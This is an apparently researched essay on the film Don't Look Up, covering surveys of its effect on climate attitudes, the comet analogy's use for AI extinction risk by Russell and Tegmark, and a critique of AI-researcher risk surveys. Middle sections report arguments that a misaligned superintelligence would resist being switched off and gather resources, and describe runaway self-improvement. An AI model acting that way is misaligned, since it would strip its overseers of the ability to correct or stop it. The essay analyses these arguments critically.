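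Merry and Payne then looked only at viewers, to see whether those more absorbed in the film held different attitudes from others in their party. Among strong Democrats, absorption made no clear difference, probably because they were already so concerned that their attitudes could hardly strengthen. Among all three kinds of Republicans, the more absorbed viewers were more likely to say that policymakers should follow climate scientists' recommendations. Among people who leaned towards either party, the more absorbed viewers were more concerned and more confident that they could act.

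None of these results by party deserves much trust on its own. The finding about people who lean Democratic seems to rest on about eight viewers. Merry and Payne compared six party groups with strong Democrats on 11 questions, and about three of those 66 comparisons would look significant by luck alone. They report more than three, so the pattern is probably not all luck.

### Republicans who watched

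Potential Energy, a non-profit marketing firm that works on climate change, had already published a less encouraging result in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* (Marshall and Lu, 2022). In a national survey with over 2,700 responses, support for immediate government action on the climate was 1% higher among Democrats who watched the film, 9% higher among independents and 15% lower among Republicans. Marshall and Lu called the film's effect polarizing. If their viewers had the same mix of parties as the Louisville viewers, support among viewers as a whole would be about 1% lower (0.459 × 1 + 0.255 × 9 − 0.274 × 15 ≈ −1.4).

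The drop among Republicans seems to be what Bramesco predicted, and the rise among independents seems to be roughly what Averbeck hoped for. But Marshall and Lu don't explain the comparison in their summary. They write that Republicans "become" less supportive, as if the firm had questioned the same people before and after the film. It may instead have compared viewers with non-viewers, which is easiest in a survey five weeks after a film's release. In that case "become" is too strong. They also don't say whether 15% means 15 percentage points.

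The number of Republican viewers was probably small too. In the Louisville survey, just under half of the viewers had watched soon after the release, which would be about 11% of Americans. In Potential Energy's sample of 2,700, that would mean some 290 viewers, about 80 of them Republicans. With a group that small, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 11 or 12 points from the non-viewers. If these guesses are about right and the figures are percentage points, the Republicans' 15 is slightly more than chance would easily produce, while the independents' 9 could be entirely due to chance.

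Absorbed Republicans in Merry and Payne's survey were friendlier to climate scientists, but both surveys could be correct. Merry and Payne compared absorbed Republicans with less absorbed ones, all of whom had seen the film, while Potential Energy reported on Republican viewers as a whole. Suppose that half of the Republicans who haven't seen the film support immediate action, and that 30 of every 100 who have seen it were absorbed. If 18 of those 30 (60%) and 17 of the other 70 (24%) support action, support among all viewers is 35%. Compared with non-viewers, support is then 15 points lower among viewers as a whole, even though it is 10 points higher among absorbed viewers.

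For this explanation to hold, the 70 unabsorbed viewers in the example would have to be only half as likely to support climate action as people who never saw the film. An irritating comedy seems unlikely to have that large an effect by itself. Some of the gap may come from chance, and some from which Republicans decided to watch.

### Who decides to watch

People in the Louisville survey chose whether to see the film, although Merry and Payne call the work an experiment in their 2023 chapter. Potential Energy's viewers probably chose too, so in both cases viewers may have differed from non-viewers before the film began.

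Imagine 1,000 Republicans, of whom 300 are worried about climate change, and a film that changes nobody's mind. Of the worried people, 30% watch it (90 people), and of the others 10% do (70 people). Worried people find a story about ignored warnings more gripping, so 60 of the 90 become absorbed in it, but only 10 of the 70. A survey afterwards would find this:

| | People | Worried about the climate | Share worried |
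|---|---|---|---|
| Did not watch | 840 | 210 | 25% |
| Watched, not absorbed | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Watched, absorbed | 70 | 60 | 86% |

In this example, absorbed viewers are more than three times as likely to be worried as non-viewers, even though the film had no effect. Worried people were more likely to watch (self-selection), and their worry also made them more likely to become absorbed (reverse causation). Adjusting for party, as Merry and Payne did, can't remove the problem, because everyone in the example is a Republican. To remove it, researchers would need to know how worried people were before they watched.

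The Louisville figures look much like this. Strong Democrats, who tend to worry most about the climate, averaged 4.08 for absorption, while weak Republicans averaged 3.37. Many viewers also rated their absorption from memory several months later, in the same survey that asked about climate change. People who care about the subject may remember the film more warmly. Merry and Payne could still have detected a real effect, but their survey can't separate it from these influences. They wrote in their 2023 chapter that engaging films can produce lasting changes in attitude, while in the summary of their 2025 article they describe associations.

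Self-selection could have affected Potential Energy's result for Republicans in either direction. The writer in The Conversation expected the people whom the film mocks to be less inclined to watch it. If so, the Republicans who watched should have been unusually sympathetic, which makes it more striking that they supported climate action less than those who didn't. But Republicans who follow politics closely may be more likely to watch a widely debated film, and more hostile to climate policy to begin with. They would lower the viewers' average even if the film didn't change their minds.

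### Jokes about the climate

Experiments on satire avoid this difficulty, because researchers decide at random who sees what. Droog and Burgers (2024), in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, ran six of them on 3,139 Americans in January and February 2022, while people were still arguing about the film. Two of the six, with 486 and 489 people, were about climate change. Participants read a short made-up transcript of *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme. One version made its point with a comic comparison, another with a comic exaggeration, and a third with no joke. (In the experiments about student debt, the exaggeration was that people will still be paying off their loans after a thousand years in heaven.)

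The table gives participants' average ratings for climate change. They rated how strongly they believed it is a problem for the planet from 0 to 100, and their worry and anger from 1 to 7.

| Version | Belief, first experiment | Belief, second experiment | Worry, second experiment | Anger, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic comparison | 82.1 | 78.5 | 3.30 | 2.31 |
| Comic exaggeration | 83.4 | 80.3 | 3.70 | 2.50 |
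| No joke | 78.2 | 79.4 | 4.13 | 3.18 |

The differences in belief are small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, people who read a joke averaged 79.4, the same as those who didn't. But people who read the comic comparison were less worried than those who read the plain version, and both jokes left readers less angry. In the first experiment, people who read a joke were also more inclined to dismiss the message as not serious.

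Droog and Burgers think that humour has opposing effects. Across their topics, people agreed more with a message when they found it funny, and less when they dismissed it as a joke or felt less worried, so the overall effect was about zero. This explanation is less certain than the finding itself, because the researchers randomly assigned who read a joke, but not who was amused or worried by it.

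If jokes make a danger feel less worrying, that is a little awkward for McKay, who chose comedy partly to reach people who would avoid an earnest film about the climate. These experiments don't support Bramesco either, since the jokes drove nobody away, but they hardly test his prediction, which was about viewers who feel that a film looks down on them. Droog and Burgers deliberately left politicians out of their transcripts, and their participants leaned liberal and already rated the problem at about 80 out of 100. Reading a few lines of transcript is also very different from watching a feature film. And because everyone in the climate experiments read something about the climate, we can't tell whether any version changed minds.

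In a later experiment, reported in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly gave climate sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or a control article. Among the 935 people analysed, the climate articles raised a combined measure of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations by 0.072 of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read one would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group only about 52% of the time. Belief that the problem is urgent rose more, by 0.23 of a standard deviation.

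So sceptics don't always recoil from a message they dislike, though they sometimes do. Merry and Payne's chapter in Buckley and colleagues cites an experiment they ran with Jason Gainous, which found evidence of conservatives moving in the opposite direction to the one intended. The experiment with newspaper articles makes Bramesco's prediction less likely in general, but it doesn't show how sceptics respond to ridicule, because newspaper articles don't usually make fun of their readers.

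### A randomised test

A proper test of the film would require choosing at random who watches it. Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado (2024), in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, used random assignment to test climate fiction on 1,085 British adults, following a plan they registered in advance. They compared stories in text, audio and video, and measured donations to charity as well as opinions. Donations are a useful measure because people can tell a researcher they support climate action without giving up any money.

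To test the effect of *Don't Look Up*, researchers would recruit people who hadn't seen it and, a few weeks before the viewing, ask their views on several political subjects so that the climate questions didn't stand out. They would then assign half of each political group (Democrats, independents and Republicans) to watch it and the rest to watch another comedy of about the same length. A third group could watch *Deep Impact*, a 1998 film that treats a comet seriously. If Republicans reacted badly to *Don't Look Up* but not to *Deep Impact*, the mockery would be a more likely reason than the comet.

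The researchers would have to keep everyone in the analysis, including people who turned the film off after 20 minutes. Bramesco expects offended viewers to stop listening, so leaving out the people who quit would remove the best evidence for his prediction.

The test would also have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 of a standard deviation with reasonable confidence takes about 400 people in each group. Dividing viewers by three political affiliations and two films makes six groups, so the test would need about 2,400 people and 5,500 hours of viewing. If the film's effect were as small as the 0.072 for newspaper articles, the researchers would need about 18,000 people.

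Researchers could also vary absorption at random, for example by interrupting the film for half of the viewers. They could seat some viewers with an audience, since Ethan Zuckerman found the film smug at home and funny in a cinema. Even then, the result would apply to people paid to watch, while a Republican at home can choose something else. To study ordinary viewing, researchers could instead send a random half of a large sample a reminder that the film is on Netflix, and compare everyone who got the reminder with everyone who didn't. That would need even more people, because most would ignore the reminder.

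Neither design would measure the film's effect on people who never saw it but heard others arguing about it. The writer in The Conversation thought that starting such conversations would probably be the film's most important long-term result. If so, the conversations didn't sustain news coverage, which declined in the years after the release.

A questionnaire for viewers of *Don't Look Up* should cover more than climate change. *Impact of Films* describes how *JFK*, Oliver Stone's film about the Kennedy assassination, changed what viewers thought about the causes of the assassination but generally not their political beliefs. Viewers of Adam McKay's film might likewise think less of morning television and technology billionaires without changing their views on climate policy. McKay told one interviewer that he would be happy with roughly that result.

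## How did the comparison come to be used for AI?

People who worry about AI were using an asteroid as an analogy before McKay wrote his script, partly in response to a joke by Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher. In 2016 Ng said that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the danger was too remote to be worth anyone's time.

The danger he had in mind was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most of the researchers who fear it worry that it will be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend, rather than that it will hate people. A machine could acquire such a goal just because someone gave a poor description of what they wanted.

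### An asteroid due in 2069

Also in 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a distant danger can still be serious. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years." Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

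In 2016 climate change was the familiar danger that helped to explain AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell instead imagined a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives.

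As an invented example, suppose that in 2019 engineers think preparing a deflection might take 10, 30 or 60 years, each equally likely. If they start at once, they have 50 years and fail only in the 60-year case, a one-in-three chance. If they wait until 2049, they have 20 years and a two-in-three chance of failure. If they wait until 2068, they are certain to fail.

Russell also answered the joke about Mars. Nobody is trying to move billions of people there, he wrote, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He said a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes this reply.

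The asteroid comparison is less helpful against a more careful version of Ng's view. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists the objection that work on AI safety wastes people and computing power if superintelligence is hundreds of years away. An engineer in 2019 would know roughly what she had to deflect in 2069, but a safety researcher didn't know how a superintelligent machine would work, so some of her early effort might turn out to be useless. That risk is a reason to choose early projects carefully, but it hardly justifies doing nothing.

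Russell assumed that people would respond sensibly to an asteroid, with "a worldwide emergency project", and his argument works only if readers assume the same. Two years later, McKay made a film in which people do nearly the opposite.

### Detaching the film from the climate

Applying *Don't Look Up* to AI meant reading it as more than a climate allegory. Tyler Austin Harper argued for this broader reading in a Slate essay soon after the film's release, and Mother Jones republished the essay as *If You Think “Don’t Look Up” Is Just an Allegory About Climate*. He accepted the climate reading but thought it could keep viewers from seeing other dangers. To him, the film showed a species that might go extinct in several ways, including nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and "malevolent artificial intelligence". He complained that most of these dangers get very little study or money. He cited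 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies human extinction, who pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of less than $2 million, smaller than that of an average American McDonald's.

Harper also saw that Isherwell is sincere. He believes his minerals will end poverty, takes offence when someone calls him a businessman, and says that "the evolution of the human species" is at stake. Harper thought real technology billionaires were similar. They give money to prevent human extinction and also invest in ventures that might profit from the rescue, and outsiders struggle to tell the two motives apart. He was still glad somebody was paying for the research. One of the organisations he named was the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, later did more than anyone to connect the film with AI.

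Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring, gave comets, supervolcanoes and pandemics as his examples, not AI, but his explanation of why people neglect such threats applies easily to it too. He wrote that if disasters that kill everyone happened often, nobody would be alive. Because they are so unusual, they sound weird, and so do people who talk about them a lot. Politics and journalism deal mostly with things that happen all the time, especially who is fighting whom. He thought a candidate who went on *Meet the Press* and made supervolcanoes a top priority would be widely mocked. In 2021 a candidate who said the same about superintelligence would probably have fared no better.

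Some viewers who already worried about AI made the comparison without prompting from Harper or Yglesias. In online discussions, they saw an AI apocalypse in the film as readily as global warming, and one wondered why the scientists didn't band together and act without the government. Others replied that a confirmed comet is very different from a conjecture experts still debate.

### Tegmark's essay

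Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, developed the comparison into a full argument in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), published in Time on 25 April 2023. He asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He says you might expect humanity to hurry to deflect it. He then replaces the asteroid with superintelligence and the astronomers with AI researchers, half of whom, he reports, give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. He presents this figure, which comes from a 2022 survey, with less caution than the survey warrants. He sees "denial, mockery, and resignation" instead of a rescue mission.

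Tegmark's argument up to this point is much like Russell's. He then turns to Don't Look Up, which many fellow scientists had called their favourite film ever because it made comedy out of their years of being ignored. He acknowledges that it was intended as a climate satire, but calls it "an even better parody of humanity's reaction to the rise of AI".

This creates a small tension in the essay. Tegmark uses the thought experiment to show what a sensible response would be, and it relies on the reader believing that people would deal with a real asteroid. He uses the film, which satirizes people who don't, to describe the response he sees. A reader who finds the film convincing about asteroids should therefore find the essay's opening less convincing.

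He supports the words "even better" indirectly, by listing 13 replies that he says people give to warnings about AI and rewriting each as a remark about an asteroid. The table sorts the replies into five groups and pairs each group with the closest part of the film.

| Kind of reply | Tegmark's headings | Closest part of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "There is no asteroid"; "The asteroid will stop before hitting us"; "The asteroid will almost stop"; "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | The "Don't Look Up" rallies; the head of NASA's announcement that there is nothing to worry about |
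| Delay | "It won't hit us for a long time"; "We've already taken all necessary precautions" | Orlean's decision to "sit tight and assess" |
| Distraction | "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems"; "Don't talk about the asteroid" | *The Daily Rip*, where the comet comes after a pop star's break-up |
| Profit | "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable"; "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | The mission that Orlean calls back so that Isherwell can mine the comet |
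| Resignation | "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid"; "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life"; "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Dibiasky giving up her campaign and taking a job in a shop |

Tegmark connects only the reply about value to a specific plot turn, and some of the other replies match the film only loosely. For example, Isherwell, who has a place on the escape ship, comes closest to welcoming the comet as a stage of cosmic life when he talks about evolution.

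### What he says to each reply

Tegmark mostly argues against denial. Some people tell him that machines will never match human intelligence because it is something mysterious that only brains can have. He calls this "carbon chauvinism". He argues that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon does it. He invites anyone who disagrees to publicly name the tasks that AI will never be able to do.

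Other people accept that companies may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can learn most of the intellectual tasks humans can, including AI development. But they talk as if progress would then stop. He answers with an old argument by the mathematician Irving J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

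Tegmark thinks that without humans in the loop, the time AI takes to double in power might fall from years to weeks or hours. He puts the physical limit on computation at about 10³³ times the 2023 level. Reaching it would take about 110 doublings, which would last more than a century at one a year but only about two years at one a week. Nobody knows whether machines could keep up that pace, since even a brilliant designer has to wait for factories to make chips and for experiments to finish. But if AI achieved even a small part of this speedup, people would have much less time to react than they are used to.

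When others object that the language models of 2023 can't improve themselves so quickly, he replies that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. He says better designs must exist, because Einstein's brain was better than GPT-4 at physics, learned from far less data and ran on 12 watts.

The last form of denial is that superintelligence will arrive and do no harm. Tegmark explains misalignment with the West African black rhino. People drove it extinct because they were cleverer and had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos. He expects a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. Russell had made the same point in 2019. A machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off, as long as it can work out that it won't achieve its objective once it is off.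 Russell also doubted that a cleverer machine would naturally develop better goals, writing that making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

The essay's most important argument is about what a machine would do if it pursued one objective relentlessly. The film has nothing like it, because a comet has no goals. Whether real AI systems will behave that way is a separate question, which the comparison with an asteroid doesn't help answer.

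Tegmark addresses delay by quoting Ng's joke and then Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Hinton had until recently expected AGI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Tegmark concludes that superintelligence is a nearer-term problem than climate change or most people's retirement. He also lists four things that, according to past wisdom, companies should not do with a powerful AI: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, let outsiders build it into their own programs, or start an arms race. He says the industry had already done all four.

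Some people say that talk of extinction distracts from bias, surveillance or lost jobs. He answers that he wants more work on all of those problems. But he writes that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from them is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change, which is what McKay's comet stood for.

Tegmark's case also gets some of its force from replacing "superintelligence" with "asteroid". Almost any reply sounds silly after that change, because readers picture a rock that astronomers have already measured. Most people who call AI extinction a distraction doubt that the threat exists. Tegmark does argue against that doubt under his first few headings, but a reader who isn't persuaded there has no reason to find the remaining replies silly.

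He offers several explanations for the silence. Technology companies fear regulation, and researchers fear losing their funding, much of which comes from those companies. People also find it hard to forecast exponential change or to fear something they have never experienced. He cites past and present presidents of the largest AI society, who had recently endorsed work on a long list of AI risks that did not include superintelligence.

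The replies about profit fit the film best, because Isherwell wants the comet itself, just as AI companies want to build what Tegmark fears. But Tegmark shares more of Isherwell's hopes than Mindy does. He thinks superintelligence could end disease and poverty and help humanity flourish for billions of years, if someone first makes sure its goals are aligned with ours. He objects to the companies building it before that is done.

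He has less to say about resignation. He writes that people may hold as gloomy an opinion of humanity as they like, but that this doesn't entitle them to doom everyone else. He tells those who think superintelligence is inevitable that not trying is the surest way to fail. The essay ends with the words "Just look up!"

### A pause

A month before Tegmark's article in Time, his institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the total at more than 30,000 signatures. In the article, Tegmark complained that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had agreed to the pause, though both had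 spoken publicly about the dangers.

The pause was supposed to give people time to set safety standards. The objection he heard most often was "But China!", which he recast as a reply about making the asteroid hit the United States first. He doubted that six months would change who was ahead, and thought the contest was probably "a suicide race" that neither country could win. He conceded that no company could pause alone.

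Tegmark's proposed pause fits the comet comparison awkwardly, because a pause is possible only if people are building the thing he fears, and nobody launched the comet. The next proposal was vaguer. According to Brookings, two months after the letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence calling for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

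### Sirota's interviews

David Sirota, who had come up with the comet, invited Tegmark onto his podcast at The Lever soon after the essay appeared. Sirota told listeners that AI had terrified him since he saw *The Terminator*. His main worry was much like the one behind *Don't Look Up*. Private companies were doing most of the research, and he thought they rarely put the public good ahead of profit unless regulation or public pressure made them.

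When Sirota asked about the essay, Tegmark said the asteroid was superintelligence, not the loss of jobs, which plenty of people were already discussing. He said he had given countless interviews since the open letter, and even the journalists preferred to talk about jobs or misinformation. When he raised superintelligence, they told him it was too long-term and speculative. He thought it might be two years away. That guess was too early, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about the danger.

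Tegmark also drew a lesson from the film about how badly public conversation works. He had been warning about superintelligence for about nine years, but had never imagined that companies could announce they were building AGI, and admit they were getting close, while the public paid more attention to reality television. He told Sirota that he probably wouldn't have made that mistake if he had seen the film earlier. McKay had described the film similarly. In a remark that the World Economic Forum's interviewer read back to him, he said it was about how "we've just broken and shattered the ways that we talk to each other".

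But Tegmark described the AI companies very differently from how the film portrays Isherwell and Orlean. He had met the people who run the companies and thought they were good people who knew the technology was frightening. He blamed Moloch, his name for a race in which everyone does something they would all prefer to avoid. Fishing fleets empty a sea this way, much as countries free-ride on each other's emissions cuts. No rival forces Orlean to call back the rockets, so if Tegmark is right about the companies, the film leaves out much of the reason they won't stop.

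Tegmark wanted AI companies to have to show a regulator that a new system does more good than harm before selling it, as drug companies must with a new vaccine. Sirota liked the parallel but pointed out that a pill stays the same after approval, while an AI system that keeps learning might be safe now and unsafe later. Tegmark called this an excellent point, then said that lobbying and the speed of the technology were the main reasons governments hadn't regulated AI.

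Liron Shapira, who wanted a firmer answer, also asked Sirota in *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI* whether he agreed that the looming planetary threat is rogue AI. According to Shapira's introduction, Sirota sometimes feels that he is living inside his own film. They discuss concentrated power, the NAFTA trade agreement and job losses to AI, and reach superintelligence only after about 25 minutes.

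### Paris and after

In February 2025, governments and companies met in Paris for the third in a series of international AI summits. Vincent Ginis, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote in the newspaper De Standaard that the world had just had its *Don't Look Up* moment with AI. He was a little embarrassed to use the metaphor, because his one regret when the film came out had been knowing how often people would overuse it in opinion pieces.

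Ginis objected to the Paris summit's agenda. Delegates at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had still discussed fundamental risks, but in Paris, he wrote, they discussed who would get AI, who would control it and who would stay ahead. In the same week, news emerged that Altman had told Donald Trump that AGI could arrive during his presidency, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted superintelligence by 2027 at the latest. Ginis saw lots of publicity and no concrete action. He worried that governments will stop cooperating on dangers that no country can manage alone once they treat AI companies as national assets.

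Ginis used the comet more loosely than Tegmark. He included mass unemployment and disinformation along with AI decisions that humans can't control, although Tegmark had told Sirota that jobs were not the asteroid. Ginis also admitted that scientists disagree about AI, so politicians can pick whichever view suits them. Some scientists fear criminals and authoritarian governments, some fear systems that act on their own, some fear excessive intelligence, and others doubt that current models are very capable. This disagreement weakens the comparison, because independent astronomers in the film agree about the comet.

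In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman complains about news coverage that resembles a scene from the film. He says that on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model he describes as able to hack power grids and water systems, the news didn't make the front page of any major news site. The Guardian gave more prominence to a *Vogue* cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep, who plays President Orlean.

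Public attention to AI has risen and fallen since Tegmark's essay. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy thought people had stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted an accusation that it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), but Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the film, Dibiasky's outburst on *The Daily Rip* also made her famous but didn't persuade the president to act.

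## Does a comet fit AI risk better than it fits climate change?

Tegmark called *Don't Look Up* an even better parody of the response to AI than of the response to climate change. He was judging how people react, but the comparison also depends on the threat itself. AI is the better match for the size of the disaster, because a misaligned superintelligence could in theory kill everyone, as the comet does, and climate change almost certainly won't. AI is a worse match in most other ways. Nobody can calculate the danger as astronomers calculate an orbit, well-informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands, and companies are building AI on purpose because people want it.

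### The survey behind the 10%

Tegmark's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

Each person saw a random selection of questions, and Tegmark's figure could have come from either of two. One asked people to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome at least 10%. The other asked how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause "human extinction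 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median answer of 10% from 162 people.

Both survey questions cover more than extinction. An outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone, and humanity could be disempowered but survive. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, and warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

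Another 149 people answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, whether or not humans lost control of the AI. The broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one, yet the median estimate for it was lower, at 5%. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was noise, or that the extra detail in the narrower question made its scenario seem more plausible.

The much larger 2023 survey suggests a more mundane explanation. In it, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the broad question and 51% did on the narrow one. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. The two groups hardly differed, although one median was double the other.

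### Who answered

AI Impacts chose at random who saw which question, so the 162 people who answered this one are a fair sample of the 738 who responded to the survey, even though they are less than 4% of the 4,271 researchers contacted. With 162 answers, chance can shift a share near one half by about 8 percentage points in either direction, which is tolerable.

The 83% who never replied are a bigger worry. The true share would be about 8% if none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 91% if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't rule them out from the answers alone.

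Grace thinks the bias is small, mostly because of evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no special reason to take part, and their median was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

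Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 sample still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Nobody knows how much including them would have changed the survey's results.

### What a median of 10% means

A median of 10% is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. Five researchers who say 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 90% have the same median as five who say 0%, 1%, 10%, 10% and 10%, even though the first group is far more divided. The real answers were closer to the first group's. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while others gave it enough to raise the mean to 14%.

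Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so the figure doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect one. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Tegmark's thought experiment about the astronomers is therefore stranger than it looks, because astronomers share the same observations and the same laws of motion. An astronomer's 10% is the share of possible orbits that hit the Earth. If half of them gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing extinction and a quarter said zero, people could check the calculations to find out who had made the mistake. No one can check the AI researchers' numbers in this way, because a researcher's 10% describes how worried she is.

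Her worry still matters. As Grace says, people have often assumed that nobody who works on AI fears extinction, but the surveys show that some do.

### Newer estimates

The table compares the two big surveys with a 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2026 panel. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

| Who answered | Year | What they estimated | Median |
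|---|---|---|---|
| 162 AI researchers | 2022 | Loss of control over AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| 149 AI researchers | 2022 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers | 2023 | Loss of control, as above | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Any AI cause, as above | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers | 2023 | Any AI cause, within 100 years | 5% |
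| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | The same | 10% |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The panel's 10% covers more outcomes than Tegmark's similar figure, including a disaster that kills a billion people but that most of humanity survives.

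In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so "half of AI researchers" was a fair summary of that question. In 2023, the share fell to 38%, though it was between 41% and 51% on the three questions that mentioned disempowerment. Tegmark's figure is therefore at the high end of what the surveys support.

### What experts agree on

Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at less than 0.01%. Both know the subject well. By comparison, agreement that people are warming the planet exceeds 99%, and astronomers around the world confirm Mindy's comet.

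*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the lower risk estimates, but not LeCun's, since he has argued about those ideas in public for years. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts also fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people control and another that sees it as an agent people might not control.

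Even agreement among these researchers would be weaker evidence than agreement among astronomers. Grace and her colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in building AI, not in forecasting. An astronomer who calculates orbits is an expert in predicting whether a comet will hit, which is what the president needs to know.

AI researchers do agree about some of what to do. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% thought society should give safety research a higher priority, even though 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some researchers evidently hold both views.

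### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe the ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count similar cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI resembles nothing in the past. She can calculate it from a theory, but nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and government will develop. Otherwise she can only offer a guess and ask people to trust her judgement.

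Asteroids are their exception because thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as size increases, so scientists can extend the curve to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Tegmark therefore compared AI with the danger of this kind for which probability estimates are most meaningful.

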